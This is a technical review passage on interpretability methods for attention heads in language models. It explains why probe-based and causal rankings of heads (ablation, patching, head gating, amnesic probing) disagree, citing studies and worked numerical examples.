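Group ablation avoids some of this problem. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) studied questions about a long text in which the relevant passage may share no words with the answer. They ranked heads by how strongly the information each head took from that passage pushed the model towards the correct answer token. This score uses only the direct path to the output and involves no intervention.

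They then ablated the top-ranked heads of Qwen3-8B together and compared the model's answers with the reference answers using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. The score fell from 0.401 to 0.321 with five heads ablated and to 0.000 with fifty. When they ablated random heads instead, it never fell below 0.358. With the fifty top-ranked heads ablated, the model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training, so it doesn't need those heads for every task.

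Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time from a clean run into a corrupted one. Only two of the ten heads with the largest effects were in the top ten of their own ranking, and in Gemma-3-12B only three were. They conclude that their top heads matter collectively as a circuit but may not be important individually. This is reasonable, but the mismatch could have other causes. Their ranking ignores effects that pass through later components, while patching includes them. Their mean ablation is also unusual because it averages each head's query vector, which changes where the head takes information from, instead of its output.

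Testing every possible group is impractical, since even 30 heads have over a billion subsets. One alternative is to ablate random subsets and use regression to estimate what each component contributes. Teplica and colleagues did this with whole attention and MLP layers, removing each with a probability of 20% in every trial. They also ran the usual test of removing one layer at a time. Each layer's regression score reflects its average effect when some others are missing too, so the regression is more likely than the usual test to detect layers that can stand in for one another. The same method would work for heads, though it would need many more trials.

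### Causal head gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, score all heads together in a different way. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 (fully closed) and 1 (fully open). They keep the model's own weights fixed and adjust all the gates by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

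The first term is small when the model gives the correct text $y$ a high probability after the prompt $x$. The second term gently pushes every gate open if $\lambda$ is positive and closed if it is negative. $\sigma^{-1}$ inverts the function that the probes use to turn a number into a probability, with limits that keep the push from becoming too strong.

The second term is there because an open gate could mean either that the head helps or that the head makes no difference and nothing closed the gate. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a push towards open (giving $G^+$) and once with a push towards closed ($G^-$). A facilitating head's gate stays open both times. An interfering head makes the model worse at the task, and its gate stays closed both times. An irrelevant head's gate follows the push, so it is open in $G^+$ and closed in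 $G^-$.

Nam and colleagues score each head for facilitation ($G^-$), interference ($1 - G^+$), and irrelevance ($G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$). When they closed the gates of heads with high facilitation scores, the probability of the correct text fell. It rose when they closed the gates of interfering heads and hardly changed when they closed those of irrelevant ones. Ranking heads only by the size of their effect would mix the helpful heads with the harmful ones.

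Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. On questions about syntax, 25.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, and 63.0% had an irrelevance score that high. On mathematical reasoning, the figures were 52.6% and 39.0%. But the labels often changed when they repeated the fitting with a different random seed. For syntax, between 68% and 73% of heads counted as facilitating in at least one of ten runs, and only 0.7% to 1.5% did so in all ten. The results for mathematics were more stable, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in every run.

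Nam and colleagues take this as evidence that a model contains several overlapping groups of heads, any of which is sufficient for the task. A head would then be essential in one group and dispensable in another. Such redundancy would produce the variation between runs, though some of it could also come from small, arbitrary differences in the gates that the fitting procedure finds. Either way, a label from a single run is not a fixed property of the head.

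The method's scores partly agree with those from patching. Nam and colleagues took each head's best facilitation score over ten runs in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found that heads with an unusually high average indirect effect scored higher than the other heads. They argue that patching rarely identifies a head that doesn't matter but misses many that do.

### Choosing the measure of behaviour

The choice of measure $M$ can alter a ranking as much as the choice of intervention does. Probability is easy to understand, but the same increase in a logit can change it by very different amounts, depending on where it starts. In the antonym example, adding 0.85 to the logit of "small" raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.11, a gain of 6 points. The same addition would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.70, a gain of 20 points. Averages of probability changes therefore give most weight to prompts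 where the probability was already near 0.50.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It rises by 0.85 in both cases. It is unaffected by heads that raise both answers' logits equally, such as one that signals only that an adjective should come next. In denoising, however, the corrupted run often favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely disrupts the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately.

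Accuracy can hide real effects because it changes only when the top answer does. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and the rest of the model subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Removing either head alone leaves a difference of 1, so the answer stays correct and accuracy doesn't change. Removing both leaves −1, and the answer is wrong. The logit difference, however, falls by 2 when either head is removed.

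Generated text is closest to what users see, and for behaviours such as refusal it may be the only conclusive measure. A reply that begins with "I" could continue "I can't help with that" or "I can explain", so the logit of the first word is an imperfect measure of refusal. But generating and grading full replies takes longer, and a yes-or-no grade has the same limitations as accuracy.

Researchers often divide the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery. This makes prompts easier to compare, but it fails when the gap is small. Gupta and colleagues found that one way of corrupting their 50-number task barely changed the average prediction. Some heads then seemed to have large percentage effects, but these effects were unstable across random seeds, and the researchers discarded them.

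A causal score can measure change in a probe's output rather than in the model's behaviour. Teplica and colleagues removed one attention or MLP layer at a time and recorded how much both a probe's output and the model's accuracy changed. They had trained the probe to predict, from the last layer's activations at the end of a question, what share of 32 sampled answers would be correct. Its output serves as an estimate of the model's confidence.

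Across eight models and five question sets, the layers that affected accuracy also tended to affect the probe's output. The relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. In the median case, the change in the probe's output explained about a third of the variation in accuracy. Teplica and colleagues conclude that largely the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the confidence signal.

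The evidence is weaker for individual heads, because a layer that matters for both could contain one head that affects the answer and another that affects the confidence signal. Removing a whole layer may also damage everything after it, which would lower both measures regardless of the layer's specific role. Teplica and colleagues used only the size of the change and ignored its direction, because severe damage sometimes raised the probe's confidence. Such damage generally did not make the model more accurate, so a researcher who relied on the probe alone could have mistaken a damaged model for a confident one.

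This kind of score is causal, but it measures a head's effect on what a probe can decode, not on the model's output.

### How to read a causal score

A strong causal claim needs consistent results from several of these tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that the effect carries over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated parts of the model as a control.

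A single causal score shows only how much one intervention changed one metric on one set of prompts. In the antonym example, the score shows that inserting the head's average clean output at the last token of a shuffled prompt raised the probability of the right antonym by 6 points. The model might still produce the right antonym on clean prompts without the head, and the head might do nothing for antonyms in ordinary prose.

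## Why do the two rankings disagree?

A head's probe score and causal score both depend on how the head's output differs between two classes of prompt. The probe score depends on the size of that difference relative to the noise in the output, whereas the causal score depends on how later layers process the difference.

### Two formulas with one term in common

When the two classes are equally common and bell-shaped, the class mean difference $\delta$ and the shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ determine the best accuracy of a linear probe:

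$$\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\right)$$

Attribution patching gives a matching estimate of the causal score. Patching the head's output from a positive prompt into a run on a negative one changes the residual stream by $W_O\delta$ on average. If $g$ is the gradient of the behaviour measure $M$ with respect to the stream at that point, the estimated change in $M$ is

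$$g^{\top} W_O\, \delta$$

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, choose heads for steering by a score of much the same form.

Both formulas contain $\delta$, so a head with no difference between its class means has a probe accuracy of 50% and a patching effect of zero. For any other head, either score can change without the other. Halving the noise raises the probe accuracy but leaves the patching effect unchanged. Halving the whole output, both signal and noise, halves the patching effect but leaves the probe accuracy unchanged.

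The rankings also disagree because a probe can use a class difference in any direction, while the patching effect depends only on the part of $\delta$ along $W_O^{\top}g$. A head in LLaMA-7B outputs 128 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.09. A class difference in a direction unrelated to $W_O^{\top}g$ would therefore typically have about 9% of the effect of an equally large difference along it.

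### Four heads and four rankings

Suppose a model has four heads that each output two numbers. The output matrix leaves these numbers unchanged, and the behaviour $M$ is the sum of the four heads' second numbers, so $g = (0, 1)$. Each number from heads A and B has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the numbers from C and D have no noise.

Head A's output averages $(2, 0)$ on positive prompts and $(-2, 0)$ on negative ones. The averages are four standard deviations apart, so a probe classifies $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$ of prompts correctly. Patching has no effect, because the second coordinate is the same in both classes.

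Head B's output averages $(0, 0.5)$ on positive prompts and $(0, -0.5)$ on negative ones. A probe classifies only $\Phi(0.5) = 69.1\%$ of prompts correctly, but patching the head raises $M$ by 1.0.

Head C outputs $(0, 3)$ on every prompt, so a probe does no better than guessing. Replacing the output with zeros lowers $M$ by 3, while replacing it with its average leaves $M$ unchanged.

Head D outputs $(0, 0)$ in a normal run. If a researcher ablates B, D outputs whatever B would have.

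The table gives each head's scores, with the ablation effects measured on positive prompts, where $M$ averages 3.5.

| Head | Probe accuracy | Rise in $M$ from patching | Fall in $M$ from zero ablation | Fall in $M$ from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 69.1% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| D | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ranked first** | A | B | C | None |

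Mean-ablating B alone does not change $M$, even though B accounts for the whole difference in behaviour between the classes. Without D, ablating B would lower $M$ by 0.5, and ablating B and D together also lowers it by 0.5.

### Signals that later layers do not use

Like head A, parts of real networks can carry a clear signal that has no effect, sometimes because it arrives too late. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count the shapes in simple images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and computes its answer from one extra token called CLS. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count, from 1 to 10, from a single token. They also patched tokens between images with different counts.

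In the final layers, probes on tokens that contained an object were over 90% accurate, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. An object token can affect the answer only if a later layer moves its information to CLS, and few or no later layers remain. Similarly, a head in the last layer of a language model can affect the next token only through its output at the final position, even if a probe can decode information from its output at other positions.

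CLS showed a mismatch too. Probes on it passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention was still adding new information to CLS, which would reduce the effect of a patch.

They also found tokens with the opposite pattern. In the middle layers, they took an object's token from an image with two objects and patched it into the same place in an image that had only that object. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes on such tokens recovered the count poorly. But the probe's task was harder, because it had to identify the exact count out of ten, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. A token with a rough signal for "more objects" could change the answer even if a probe couldn't recover the exact count from it. In one test with a three-object image, patching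 did move the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

A signal can also lie in a direction that later layers hardly use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model had been told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each.

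Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also in the top 100 of the other list, although chance would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features.

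The contrast between 27% and 6% overstates the gap, because the 27% came from removing 54 features. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

The second formula helps explain why neither list was a good guide. A patching effect is the product of how much a signal changes and how sensitive the model is to the change. The probe's list ranked features only by their alignment with the probe's direction, and the other list only by sensitivity, so neither accounted for how active a feature was. Removing the 16 most sensitive features flipped 5.4% of answers. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by combining alignment with activity, removing them flipped 17.6%, close to the 18.1%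 flipped by removing the probe's entire direction. So the model used the probe's direction, at least in the one layer they studied, but alignment alone was a poor way to identify which features mattered.

### Amnesic probing and redundant copies

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran an early test of whether a language model uses what a probe can decode. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's vectors, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

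Deleting information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so BERT seemed to use the part-of-speech information. A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for guessing, but deleting this information left word-prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before.

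Six properties are too few to support Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that probe accuracy and importance for word prediction are not correlated. The rank correlation was only about 0.09, but with six points it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The phrase-boundary result has an exception. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, deleting information about phrase starts lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from deleting random directions.

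*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) later repeated the experiment for three of the properties and found that the deletion method removed too much. Deleting each word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 4.7%, so the first drop is not evidence about grammatical roles in particular.

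Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more selective methods. Mean projection deletes only the directions that separate the class averages, and LEACE removes all linearly decodable information about a property while disturbing everything else less. Accuracy fell to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while matching random deletions left it near 94%. BERT seems to use grammatical roles, but far less than the original drop of 87 points suggested. They did not have the data to repeat the phrase-boundary test, but deleting too much is unlikely to explain the original result, since that deletion did not reduce accuracy.

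Other studies delete too little. Many delete only the single direction that a probe uses. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example of how this can mislead. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. If later layers also read the second number, the model's behaviour doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use $y$.

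Jiang tested this in small networks, including transformers, on three tasks with a known correct internal variable. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe's accuracy after the deletion was within 0.02 of the original. On one task, tracking whether the number of 1s so far in a string was odd or even, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by less than 5%, so the variable looked unused. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. Deleting about 96 of the transformer's 128 directions removed 94.5% of its accuracy above chance, while deleting as many random directions had almost no effect, so the variable was essential after all.

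The random control makes this result convincing for the odd-or-even task, but the evidence is weaker for a task with nested brackets, where random deletions of a similar size were also very damaging. However, Jiang found one run in which a network no longer needed the variable. The network used Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Deleting 23 directions left a new probe performing close to chance, but the network still solved the task.

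*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem with a truth probe. After the researchers deleted their probe's direction, the truth label was still fully decodable, so they call the ablation result uninterpretable rather than negative.

Whole heads may also duplicate one another. If they do, they could all have high probe scores and causal scores of zero. Li and colleagues' joint probe suggests that heads share a lot of information about truth. A low causal score doesn't show that the model ignores what a head encodes, because the model may get the same information elsewhere.

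### Correlates of the label

A head can score well on a probe by carrying any signal that correlates with the label. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels after the deletion and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered fully when they restored parts of speech but reached only 73.8% when they restored grammatical roles, so deleting the roles must have removed other useful information too. They mention a word's position in the sentence as one correlate, so a head that tracks only position could get a fairly good probe score for grammatical role.

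Some tasks have built-in correlates. In a string of nested brackets, the depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. Jiang points out that this equals the opening brackets so far minus the closing ones, so a probe can read depth from any network that keeps those two counts. Depth does not determine which bracket can close next. The strings "([" and "[(" both have depth two, but the next closing bracket must be "]" in the first and ")" in the second.

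In the two formulas, a correlate contributes to $\delta$ and so always helps the probe, but it adds to the patching effect only if later layers use it for the behaviour. Correlates can still distort causal scores. If the true statements in a dataset contain "not" more often than the false ones, patching from one to the other transfers the negation along with the truth. A head that handles only negation could then change the model's answer and get a high causal score for truthfulness. Pairs of prompts that differ in a single fact reduce this problem for both scores.

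### Constant outputs

Head C matters because it always adds the same amount. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, an influential study of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. They examined how the model continues a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output.

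They used mean ablation instead, but took the averages from sentences with three different names. Their main sentences always repeat one name, so a head that detects the repetition gives much the same output every time. Replacing that output with its average over those sentences would barely change it, and ablating the head would seem to have no effect. Using the average from the three-name sentences removes the repetition signal. Probes have a similar limitation. If every training sentence contained a repeated name, the label "a name is repeated" would never vary, so a probe couldn't be trained to detect the repetition.

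Constant outputs also make it hard to compare heads by zero ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all interventions on one scale, where 1 is the head's normal output, −1 is its output on a matched prompt from the opposite class, and 0 is halfway between them. The head in the earlier example outputs 10.2 on a true statement and 9.8 on a false one. Setting its output to zero on the true statement gives a value of −50, a change about 25 times as large as swapping in the output from the false statement. For a head with outputs of 0.2 and −0.2, zero is halfway, so ranking the two heads by zero ablation would compare a change of 51 units with a change of 1.

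### Routing

Some heads affect the answer by changing where other heads attend. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the final position. On average, 59% of these heads' attention went to "Mary". They copied the right name because four "S-inhibition" heads in earlier layers altered the name movers' queries so that they attended less to "John".

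According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), most of the signal from these four heads concerns position, and amounts to an instruction not to attend to the first name or not to attend to the second. A probe for the position of the repeated name should therefore do well on these heads, while a probe for the answer ("Mary" or some other name) would score poorly. The heads could rank near the top by causal score and near the bottom by probe score just because the researcher chose a label that doesn't match what the heads encode.

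In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets. Routing was also central in these models. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. In one of the basic models, probes could recover the nesting depth at each point (a correlation of 0.67 with the true value) and, less well, the distance between brackets in the nested structure (0.35).

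Deleting the two directions most closely tied to distance had no effect on accuracy, whereas deleting two random directions lowered it by about 20 percentage points. Deleting the direction for depth also had no effect in the harder versions of the task. But when Sharma and colleagues stopped the head in the second layer from drawing on the matching open bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

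Sharma and colleagues conclude that decodability alone does not imply causal use, but in another of their experiments, the head does seem to use the decoded information to find the matching bracket. When they removed the probe's directions from the head's queries and keys, its attention to that bracket fell by at least 0.78 from a normal level of about 0.98.

Timing could explain why deleting the same information from the residual stream had no effect. The probes used the output of the final layer, and by that point the head has already found the bracket. But Sharma and colleagues do not compare the query and key result with random deletions, so part of the fall may come from general damage. The models also have only one head per layer, so there is no ranking of heads to compare. The results still show that a head can be essential because of a single connection, which a probe on its output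 would not reveal.

### Suppression

Wang and colleagues also found two "negative name movers" in GPT-2 small, heads that draw on the correct name, as the name movers do, but lower its logit. Since their outputs depend on that name, a probe should be able to decode the answer from them. Yet removing their contribution makes the model favour the right answer more strongly. A causal ranking would put these heads last if it took the sign of the effect into account, but near the top if it used only the size.

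It's not obvious why a model would learn to do this. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident, which would reduce the loss from its mistakes during training. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) suggest that suppression corrects an overshoot. In the four smallest of the six models they compared, the preference for the right name rose above its final level in the middle layers and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the output, and suppression was weak. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed the overshoot and the suppression together without changing either.

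### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues gave one of the first accounts of self-repair. When they ablated the name movers, other heads began to copy the name to the final position. These "backup name movers" contributed little in a normal run, much like head D. Ahmad and colleagues summarise two later studies. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues observed similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to the model's normalisation step and partly to a small number of neurons, and concluded that it probably has no single mechanism.

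Self-repair lowers an ablated head's causal score but leaves its probe score unchanged, because probes are trained on normal runs. An important head can therefore rank high by probe score and low by causal score.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is not a reaction to damage. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. They gradually weakened and reversed the signal in these neurons and measured how the contributions of later components changed. Of 81 components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Most of the 68 were counterweights, which oppose the signal in a normal run and oppose it less as it weakens.

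Suppose instead that head D always outputs −0.4 times B's second number. On positive prompts, B adds 0.5 to $M$ and D subtracts 0.2. Ablating B removes both contributions, so $M$ falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5. The drop is smaller only because D stops subtracting, but it would look as if D were compensating for the loss of B. The effect of patching B also falls, from 1.0 to 0.6. Because D's output is now a scaled copy of B's, a probe on D is right 69.1% of the time, the same as on B, even though D's own causal effect is negative.

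The evidence for this account is good but limited. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at three strengths of the signal. These lines predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. But the main experiments used one task, and most of the examples Ahmad and colleagues describe are neurons, not heads. They also tested heads in GPT-2 small on the name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights. The other three did not fit the pattern, so some may work as true backups.

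Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured how much other components compensate for ablated heads. On the same name task, they ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. They then compared the fall in the right name's lead over the wrong name with the amount those heads had directly added to it. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top ten heads lowered the lead by 0.97 logits less than their direct contribution. Other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 of this difference, weaker suppression accounted for 0.32, and the final normalisation step accounted for the rest.

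Repair was much weaker in larger models. The researchers compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data, at a direct loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, more than repaired the loss, ending with a lead 0.05 logits larger than normal. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. Heads with the same direct contribution would therefore have a causal score near zero in the small model and a substantial one in the large model.

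The largest model still had some backup, however. In another test, the researchers ablated heads with a direct contribution of 0.85 logits, and the lead fell by 0.58. When they also held the main backup heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell by 0.88. Holding later heads fixed shows the loss that self-repair would otherwise hide. All these figures come from sentences built on a few templates, so large models may still repair other behaviours well.

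## How much do the rankings overlap when both are computed on the same model?

Studies that score every head in a model for what it encodes and for its causal effect find mostly different heads at the top of the two rankings, although the rankings often agree more than unrelated ones would. Nearly all of these studies measured what a head encodes with something other than a probe, which limits what they show about probe scores.

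### How to compare two rankings

The Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between head $i$'s two ranks, $N$ is the number of heads, and there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The Spearman correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. It counts every head equally, so agreement on the top few heads, which are the ones that matter, barely affects it. For example, if two rankings of 1,024 heads have the same top 20 in the same order but the other 1,004 heads are in random order, the correlation is only about 0.06.

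Top-K overlap counts the heads that two rankings share among their first $K$. If the rankings are unrelated, each head on one list has a probability of $K/N$ of being on the other, so the expected overlap is

$$K \times \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

If the two rankings were unrelated, their top-20 lists would share an average of 0.4 heads in a model with 1,024 heads, and their top-100 lists would share 9.8. With 5,120 heads, the averages would be 0.08 and 2.0. Short lists are poor evidence about weak relationships, because two random lists of 20 from 1,024 heads have no heads in common about two-thirds of the time. An overlap of zero rules out close agreement, but the rankings could still be moderately related.

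Noise in either ranking also limits how well the two can agree. Roughly,

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations that each ranking would have with a repeat of itself on new data. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, two scores that measure exactly the same thing would have an observed correlation of only about 0.73.

A researcher can estimate this limit by splitting the prompts in half, ranking the components on each half, and comparing the rankings. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this for the connections between components in models that grade text. A stable ranking can still be poor. In Gemma-3-12B, the top connections for open-ended grading were stable across halves but did not reproduce the model's behaviour.

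Even two measures of the same causal effect can disagree. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares attribution patching with full activation patching using Kendall's correlation. This is the share of head pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by full patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a top-20 list made with attribution patching, the faster method, would omit it.

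### Heads that cause an answer and heads that encode a concept

Opiełka and colleagues made the most direct comparison of heads and found that the two top-twenty lists for Llama-3.1-70B had no heads in common. They also tested three other models. Each prompt gave examples of one of seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense or plural. Each relation appeared in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

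The causal ranking orders heads by their average indirect effect over all concepts and formats. Todd and colleagues call the sum of the top-ranked heads' outputs a function vector.

For the other ranking, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. A head gets a high score if its outputs are similar for prompts about the same concept and dissimilar for prompts about different concepts, whatever the format:

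$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a^{l,h}) = \rho\left(S^{l,h},\, D\right)$$

Here $S^{l,h}_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the head's last-token outputs on prompts $i$ and $j$. $D_{ij}$ is 1 if the two prompts share a concept and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation over all pairs of prompts.

With four prompts, one about antonyms and one about synonyms in each of two formats, there are six pairs, two of which share a concept. A head scores 1 if its similarities are 0.9 for those two pairs and 0.1 for the other four, and −0.5 if they are 0.9 for the two pairs that share a format and 0.1 for the rest. Opiełka and colleagues sum the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the result a concept vector.

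The table shows how many heads the two rankings shared, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

| Model | Heads | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 1 (0.1) | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.02) | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 0 (0.1) | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

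The two lists are mostly distinct. Their top fives shared no heads in any model, and their top 100s shared at most 39. The rankings are still somewhat related, since the top-100 overlap is about three times the chance level in three of the models and nearly seven times in Qwen2.5-72B.

In an appendix, Opiełka and colleagues describe a significance test for these counts. If both lists are random, the probability of sharing at least $x$ heads is

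$$1 - \frac{1}{\binom{N}{K}} \sum_{j=0}^{x-1} \binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{K-j}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a probability of about 33% for the single shared head in the top 20, but less than one in a million for the 28 in the top 100. At the usual 5% threshold, the overlap exceeds chance in all four models for the top 100, in three for the top 50, and only in Qwen2.5-7B for the top 20. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that different heads make up the two vectors. That is right for their vectors, which combined one to five heads, but a head's score on one measure still gives some information about its score on the other.

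The test treats every head as equally likely to make either list, although both scores were highest in similar layers. If both top-100 lists were drawn at random from the same third of the model, they would share about 29 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 6 in Llama-3.1-70B and 38 in Qwen2.5-7B. They actually shared 28, 6 and 39, so depth alone could explain the excess overlap in those three models. A better test would compare the real overlap with the overlap after shuffling the heads within each layer.

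Noise in the causal ranking is unlikely to explain why the overlap is so low. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) ranked heads by their effects on English antonym prompts, then again after adding French and multiple-choice versions. The two top-100 lists shared 89% of their heads. Using the English prompts in both rankings inflates that figure somewhat, but it is far above the overlap between causal heads and concept heads. The similarity ranking could still be noisier than the causal one.

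Patching within a single format might also favour heads tied to that format. To check, Opiełka and colleagues patched outputs from one format into prompts of another in Llama-3.1-70B, in all six combinations. In each combination, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the original top five causal heads and none of the top five concept heads. The two tests that patched from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts are weak evidence, however, because the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 1 or 2 points, compared with 12 to 41 points in the other four.

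### Steering with each set of heads

Opiełka and colleagues also tested whether function vectors and concept vectors could change a model's answer. Each prompt gave three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, then two examples of English-to-French translation, then a new word. Without intervention, the models tended to translate the new word. To try to make the model apply the first relation instead, they multiplied a function vector or a concept vector by 10 or 15 and added it to the residual stream at the last token.

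For the word "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The effect of each vector depended on the format of the prompts it came from:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Starts of French words for "sweet" up 31 and 27 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
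| Multiple choice | Opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The bracket is the start of an answer such as "(d)", so the function vector had carried over the format of a multiple-choice reply. This example is a single word, but the same trade-off appeared across concepts and models. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had more consistent effects when the formats differed.

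Concept vectors did very little when the prompt contained no examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. If so, patching is a poor test of concept heads, because it scrambles the examples and then tests whether one head can restore the task. Concept heads could still affect answers despite their low causal scores. But adding a vector at ten times its normal strength doesn't show that the heads influence answers in an ordinary run.

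### Removing heads in ranked order

Removing many heads together is another way to test whether concept heads matter. Pinier and colleagues did this in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word should be "risk".

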